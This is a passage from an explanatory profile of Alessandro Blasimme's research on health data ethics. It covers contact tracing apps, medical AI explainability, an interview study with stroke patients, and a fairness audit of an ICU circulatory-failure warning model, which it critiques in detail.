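During the pandemic, Blasimme and Vayena had a chance to apply their ideas to contact tracing apps, which governments wanted millions of people to use. These apps record which phones have been near each other, usually by Bluetooth, so that a person who tests positive can alert others. By late 2020, most national apps had fewer users than expected.

In *What's next for COVID-19 apps?* (2020), Blasimme and Vayena described a circular problem. Nobody could properly measure whether the apps worked until many people used them, but population-wide use was hard to justify without proof that they worked. This resembles the Collingridge dilemma, which Blasimme had discussed in his dissertation. Blasimme and Vayena advised governments to test the apps' effectiveness, supervise their use, track public attitudes and change the design in response to people's concerns.

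The advice is more practical than the 2018 proposal because it is clear who should act. A government that runs an app can evaluate, change or withdraw it. Good oversight may not have brought in many more users, though, since people also had to know about the app and think it worth installing.

*Digital Contact Tracing Against COVID-19 in Europe* (Blasimme, Ferretti and Vayena, 2021) compared the apps of eight European countries. Privacy was central to all of them, after an intense debate among policymakers, technology experts and companies. The wider public had only a limited part in that debate, so the apps did better on data protection than on inclusiveness.

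### Healthy ageing and two research grants

In 2021, Blasimme began leading two grant-funded projects that extended this work towards prevention. According to Blasimme's CV, ERA-NET NEURON, a European funding network for brain research, supported "Optimizing the ageing brain? Situating Ethical Aspects of Dementia Prevention" from 2021 to 2024. Fondation Botnar, a Swiss foundation, funded "Enabling digital health promotion in low-to-middle income countries" from 2021 to 2023. The CV lists no partners or results for either project.

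A later paper, *Wearable Technologies for Healthy Ageing* (Canali, Ferretti and colleagues, 2024), examines how devices such as smartwatches might help older people stay well. Its subject is close to that of the dementia grant, though it is unclear whether the grant funded the paper. Blasimme wrote it with Agata Ferretti of ETH Zurich and two researchers at Politecnico di Milano. They organise the possible benefits around "intrinsic capacity", the physical and mental abilities that a person can draw on. Its five domains are locomotion, the senses, psychological aspects, cognition and vitality.

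The authors see considerable opportunities here, but also problems of access, inclusion, privacy, surveillance, autonomy and regulation. For example, a watch that detects a change in someone's walk might give early warning of a fall. It might also let relatives or an insurer monitor the wearer against their wishes, and it does nothing for people who can't afford one.

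## Medical AI: from general requirements to testing a model for fairness

Systemic oversight deals with research on health data. Clinical machine learning uses the same kind of data in treatment. A program learns patterns from past patients' records and uses them to predict, diagnose or advise. Between 2018 and 2025, Blasimme co-wrote a series of papers on the subject, which progressed from general requirements to a detailed test of one model. None covers generative AI or the wider risks of advanced AI.

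### Four requirements

*Machine learning in medicine* (Vayena, Blasimme and Cohen, 2018) sets out what developers and regulators would have to do to earn the trust of patients and doctors. Glenn Cohen works at Harvard Law School. The article is short and predates the use of large language models in medicine, but the later papers cover most of the same topics.

According to the paper, developers need permission for all the data they train on, and data protection rules differ by country. European law covers EU residents' data wherever a company processes it. The main American health privacy law covers patient records but not, for example, readings from a blood glucose app.

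Bias can enter in two ways. Records may misrepresent how common a disease is in some group, as with schizophrenia, which doctors have long overdiagnosed in African Americans. The data may also include too few people from some groups, so that a program trained mostly on older white men predicts poorly for younger black women. The authors wanted scientific societies and regulators to write standards for handling biased data, and ethics committees and similar bodies to check compliance.

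Some medical AI programs can keep learning after regulators approve them. No agency can run a trial for every update, so Vayena and colleagues ask for monitoring once a product is in use and for developers to document how their software changes.

Their claim about transparency is the most ambitious. They imagine a program that predicts genetic mutations from microscope slides of tumours, although its users don't know which features of the image matter or why. They conclude that doctors must understand "at least the fundamental inner workings" of their tools, and that developers must explain the general logic, because doctors have to tell patients basic facts about their treatment.

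It is unclear how much this demands. A developer could say that the program learned from slides of tumours with known mutations, which is true but wouldn't help a doctor tell whether the program had misread a particular slide. If the requirement goes further than that, the program in the paper's own example fails it. Doctors also prescribe lithium without knowing exactly how it works, because trials have shown that it is effective.

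### Explainability as a precondition

Two years later Blasimme took a firmer position. In *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* (2020), Amann, Blasimme and colleagues call explainability an ethical prerequisite for systems that support critical medical decisions. They use the term to mean that a person can reconstruct why a system made a prediction. Julia Amann worked in Vayena's lab, and two of the other authors worked at the Charité hospital in Berlin.

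They distinguish explaining a system in general, by showing which inputs usually matter most, from explaining why it classed one patient as high-risk, and they think some uses of AI will need both. Laboratory tests have only the general kind of explanation, since doctors know the chemistry behind a test but can't explain an individual result.

Their argument follows the four standard principles of medical ethics:

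- **Autonomy.** Patients need to know whether a program's aims match their own. One designed to maximise survival may not suit someone who cares more about avoiding suffering.
- **Beneficence.** A doctor who disagrees with a program needs some basis for deciding which of them is right.
- **Non-maleficence.** Explanations can help doctors notice when a program has misclassified a patient.
- **Justice.** They can also reveal that a program treats some groups worse than others.

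The point about autonomy resembles the argument that Blasimme and Vayena took from Raz in 2016. In both, an autonomous person needs a range of meaningful options.

One of the paper's examples is a program from Mount Sinai hospital that seemed to identify high-risk patients from X-rays but had in fact learned to recognise the machine the hospital used for its intensive-care patients. Amann and colleagues argue that explanation methods let developers catch such errors early. This is plausible, but ordinary testing also exposed the problem, since the program's performance dropped sharply when people tried it outside Mount Sinai.

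Amann and colleagues respond to two groups of critics. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that developers should use models simple enough to understand, instead of producing approximate explanations of complicated ones, and doubts that simpler models are less accurate. They reply that neural networks perform better in many uses, and that approximate explanations probably have some value. Other critics hold that a black box is acceptable if tests show that it works. Amann and colleagues accept that medicine often relies on treatments nobody can fully explain, but argue that this does not justify going without an explanation when one is available.

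That reply is reasonable, but it supports a weaker conclusion than theirs. They concede elsewhere in the paper that performance is enough where no explanation is possible. This makes explanation closer to a strong preference than a precondition, because the requirement no longer applies when developers cannot meet it. The paper is also a conceptual analysis and does not test whether doctors who see explanations make fewer mistakes.

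### What stroke patients and staff expected

Amann, Vayena and colleagues (2023) interviewed people in Germany and Switzerland between September 2019 and February 2020 for *Expectations and attitudes towards medical artificial intelligence*. Blasimme co-wrote the paper and helped sort the answers into themes. The analysis covers 33 interviews, averaging 40 minutes, with 34 people: 14 health professionals, 14 stroke survivors and 6 family members. Participants talked about their experience of stroke and their idea of AI, then read a short description of a decision-support system used on a fictional patient.

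Participants imagined AI in four roles: an administrative assistant, a source of prompts and options, an adviser whose recommendation a doctor would have to actively reject, and a system that acts on its own. Eleven of the professionals described the adviser, but none of the family members did. More than half of each group mentioned autonomous systems, though few people thought them realistic in the near future.

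Most participants liked the prospect of faster and more accurate decisions. They also wanted doctors to keep the final say and the responsibility, and worried that staff would lose skills or pay less attention to patients. Many of the problems they raised had little to do with AI, such as too little physiotherapy and having to repeat the same information to every new doctor.

Participants disagreed about explainability. Some thought doctors needed at least a rudimentary understanding of the system. Others said medicine already relies on black boxes, and one clinician admitted never checking the output of a monitoring program because there was no way to do so. Participants also disagreed about telling patients that AI had guided their care. Some compared this to the duty to warn of side effects, while others feared it would confuse or overwhelm people, especially in an emergency.

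These answers suggest that the 2020 paper's precondition is stricter than some clinicians' own standards, but they don't refute the paper, since common practice can be wrong. The authors conclude more modestly that the need for explanation may vary with the role a system plays. The sample was small and probably favoured people interested in technology, and no participant mentioned direct experience of medical AI. The interviewers also raised ethical issues when participants did not, so the study is better evidence of the range of opinions than of how common each one is.

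### An alarm for circulatory failure

In *What makes clinical machine learning fair?*, Hoche, Mineeva and colleagues (2025) examine the problem of bias from the 2018 article using a real model. Marine Hoche, Olga Mineeva and Gunnar Rätsch, machine learning researchers at ETH Zurich, wrote the paper with Vayena and Blasimme. It accompanies a software tool for checking medical warning systems, which Hoche, Mineeva and colleagues (2024) had described in *FAMEWS*. For the 2024 paper, Hoche ran all the experiments, while Blasimme supervised, gave feedback and reviewed the manuscript. His work on the 2025 paper probably also concerned ethics more than computation.

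The authors distinguish model fairness, which means similar performance for different groups of patients, from outcome fairness, which concerns differences in the patients' health once a hospital uses the model. Their twelve action points cover both, from looking for bias in the data to retraining staff who use the model badly.

Their example is a model that warns of circulatory failure up to 12 hours ahead. It makes a prediction every five minutes for each patient in intensive care, and raises an alarm if its score passes a threshold. The data come from the Inselspital, the university hospital in Bern, and cover more than 33,000 admissions from 2008 to 2016. An earlier model built on data from the same hospital predicted failure eight hours ahead. *Machine learning for early prediction of circulatory failure* (2019) reports 45,886 failures in 11,046 patients, about four per patient.

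The data did not record when a patient's circulation failed, so the developers needed a stand-in. Hoche and colleagues (2025) describe it as a lactate level above 2 millimoles per litre together with a mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg. Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues get too little oxygen. The original definition in *HiRID-ICU-Benchmark* (2021), where the model comes from, also counts high lactate as failure if the patient is receiving any drug that acts on the blood vessels, whatever the pressure. Hoche and colleagues leave this out, although it matters for patients whose doctors use drugs to keep their pressure up.

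### Why no model can satisfy every measure

Researchers have proposed over two dozen definitions of fairness, according to *What is Fair?* (2024), a review of their use in health. Hoche and colleagues list seven, though two, equal false alarm rates and equal specificity, are equivalent.

Some of the definitions conflict whenever a condition is more common in one group than in another. Three quantities are enough to show this. Recall is the share of real failures that the model detects. The false alarm rate is the share of cases without a failure that set off an alarm. Precision is the share of alarms that prove correct, and it depends on the other two and on prevalence, the share of cases with a failure:

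precision = (recall × prevalence) ÷ (recall × prevalence + false alarm rate × (1 − prevalence))

Suppose a model has a recall of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10% in two groups of 1,000 patients. In one group 350 patients have a failure, so the model gives 280 correct alarms and 65 false ones, a precision of 81%. In the other group 60 patients have a failure, so it gives 48 correct alarms and 94 false ones, a precision of 34%. Unless the model gave no false alarms, the developers could equalise precision only by making recall or the false alarm rate unequal.

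The Bern model shows the same pattern. About 35% of heart and circulation patients in the test data had a failure, compared with 6% of neurological patients. In the *FAMEWS* audit, neurological patients had a lower false alarm rate than everyone else but also the lowest precision.

Developers therefore have to choose, and Hoche and colleagues chose recall. A missed failure can kill, while a false alarm mostly takes up staff time. Recall also does not depend on prevalence, so it allows a fairer comparison between groups with different rates of failure. The team counts a failure as detected if the model gave at least one alarm in the 12 hours before it.

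This is a sensible choice for an emergency alarm, but a model that sounded the alarm constantly would have perfect recall for every group, and nurses would soon ignore it. The paper acknowledges this risk, known as alarm fatigue, and also reports measures that combine recall with precision.

### Deciding which gaps matter

The paper sets no numerical limit for an acceptable gap. Developers should consider whether a difference is statistically significant, how large it is, how many patients it affects and how much harm it could do. The figures for recall convert directly into missed failures:

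| Patients | Recall | Missed per 1,000 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.816 | 184 |
| Men | 0.793 | 207 |
| Under 50 | 0.751 | 249 |
| Neurological, original label | 0.48 | 520 |
| Neurological, changed label | 0.631 | 369 |

The model missed 23 more failures per 1,000 in men than in women. Hoche and colleagues consider this difference small and say it could be ethically acceptable. The difference may be due to chance. They tested its significance by drawing 100 random resamples of the same patients and treating the results as separate observations, so drawing more resamples would make almost any difference significant. The test data included 780 men and 393 women with at least one failure. If each had exactly one, a difference of this size would be well within sampling error.

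The authors also accept lower recall for younger patients, arguing that a mistake by the model is less likely to do them serious harm. This is more questionable. A younger patient may be more likely to survive a missed failure but stands to lose more years of life if they die, which the paper does not discuss.

The gap for neurological patients is too large to be due to chance. The model missed more than half of their failures. For failures that began six to twelve hours into a stay, the first correct alarm typically came about two and a half hours ahead, which gave roughly four hours less warning than other patients got.

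### Two goals and a changed label

Developers who decide to correct a gap need a goal. The egalitarian goal is to make the difference between the best-off and worst-off groups as small as possible. The maximin goal, which the paper takes from the philosopher John Rawls, is to do as much as possible for the worst-off group, even if others gain more. Suppose one correction gives two groups recalls of 0.70 and 0.72, and another gives them 0.74 and 0.85. The first best meets the egalitarian goal, but the second, which maximin favors, seems clearly better here because both groups have higher recall. The egalitarian goal is therefore easier to defend as a way to notice a possible problem than as a target for correcting it.

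Hoche and colleagues chose maximin because neurological patients were the one obvious outlier. They suspected that the label used to define failure didn't suit these patients. Doctors often keep their blood pressure high on purpose, and in the training data it was typically 14 mmHg above that of other patients. A fall to 70 mmHg might therefore be dangerous for them without counting as a failure. Hoche and colleagues raised the threshold for this group by 10 mmHg, to 75. Recall rose from 0.48 to 0.631, which means 151 more detections per 1,000 failures, and the gap with other patients fell from 0.346 to 0.185.

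The two recall figures are not strictly comparable, however, because the new label also changes which events count as failures. Suppose the old label gave 100 neurological failures, of which the model detected 48. If the new label added another 100 and the model detected 78 of those, recall would rise to 126 out of 200, or 0.63, but the model would still miss the same 52 original failures. The text of the paper does not include the number of failures under the new label, so readers cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from the added failures rather than from better detection of the original ones.

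The change may still be justified. If the old label misdescribed failure in these patients, the old recall figure was misleading too. But the new label has to be justified on medical grounds, not by the higher score. Specialists could mark the real failures in a sample of records without seeing either label, and the developers could then test both versions of the model against their judgement. The paper also reports that two more common corrections, adjusting the scores for each group and training separate models, did not improve results for neurological patients. If those attempts were judged by the old label, comparing them with the relabelled model is uneven as well.

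The figures also imply that recall for other patients fell slightly, from about 0.826 to 0.816, or ten more missed failures per 1,000. That matters because most failures happen to these patients. In the original test data, 1,075 of them had at least one failure, compared with 92 neurological patients. If each patient had only one failure, the change would bring about 14 extra detections among neurological patients and 11 extra misses among the others. This is a rough estimate, since many patients have several failures and the new label alters the count. The change would be justified under maximin, but by this estimate it would add little to the total number of failures detected.

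### What the Bern data could not test

The data did not include ethnicity or socio-economic status, so the authors could not check for the forms of bias that worried them most in 2018. They acknowledge this and recommend that hospitals compare health outcomes across social groups while the model is in use. Such checks are feasible. HealthManagement's *Equity signals from a deployed early warning model* reports that an evaluation of CHARTwatch, a warning system on the general medicine wards of a large academic hospital, compared patients by homelessness and neighbourhood resources.

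The paper also advises developers to examine combinations of characteristics, such as older women with a particular illness, but reports its own results for sex, age and reason for admission separately. Its advice on outcome fairness remains untested because the study used old records and no patient's care depended on the alarms. Because the framework was developed from this one model, the model can illustrate it but can't show that it works elsewhere. Other researchers can repeat the original audit because the FAMEWS code repository includes the trained models.

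Most of the twelve action points are addressed to developers, whereas the 2018 article gave much of the work to regulators and ethics committees. Hoche and colleagues doubt that legislation will contain effective fairness requirements, because each model has its own biases. Their framework is voluntary, like systemic oversight, but they expect it to help developers comply with the European Union's AI Act, which requires the detection and correction of bias.

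### Explanation or testing

The papers also differ on how to deal with opaque AI. The 2018 paper required doctors to understand the general logic of their tools, and the 2020 paper made explainability a precondition for using them. In 2025 Blasimme and his co-authors described explainable AI as one opaque system analysing another. They wrote that it can still help in studying a biased model but "does not replace the need to test and monitor" how the model treats different patients. They cited a 2021 paper by Ghassemi and colleagues whose title calls current approaches to explainable AI in health care a "false hope".

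This is more a change of emphasis than a contradiction, since explanation could be necessary without being sufficient. But the 2025 description goes too far. The 2020 paper mentions methods that people can understand directly, such as simple regression models. The FAMEWS tool ranks a model's inputs with SHAP, which uses a formula to calculate each input's contribution to a prediction. SHAP is not a second black box, although it can mislead when inputs are closely related, as the tool's developers acknowledge.

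Other writers remain divided on explainability. Giorgetti, Contissa and Basile (2025), in *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship*, ask whether it is worth pursuing and, if so, how far. *Ethical-legal implications of AI-powered healthcare in critical perspective* defends adding "explicability" to the four principles of medical ethics, so that someone can say how a system works and who is responsible for it. *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, treats explainability as a central answer to doctors' distrust of black-box systems.

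The Bern model gives some support to the later position. Hoche and colleagues found the problem with neurological patients by comparing recall and blood pressure across groups, which does not require explaining individual predictions. A doctor who knew that the model missed half of these patients' failures would have good reason not to rely on the absence of an alarm. Group figures are less useful to a doctor who needs to know what set off one surprising alarm.
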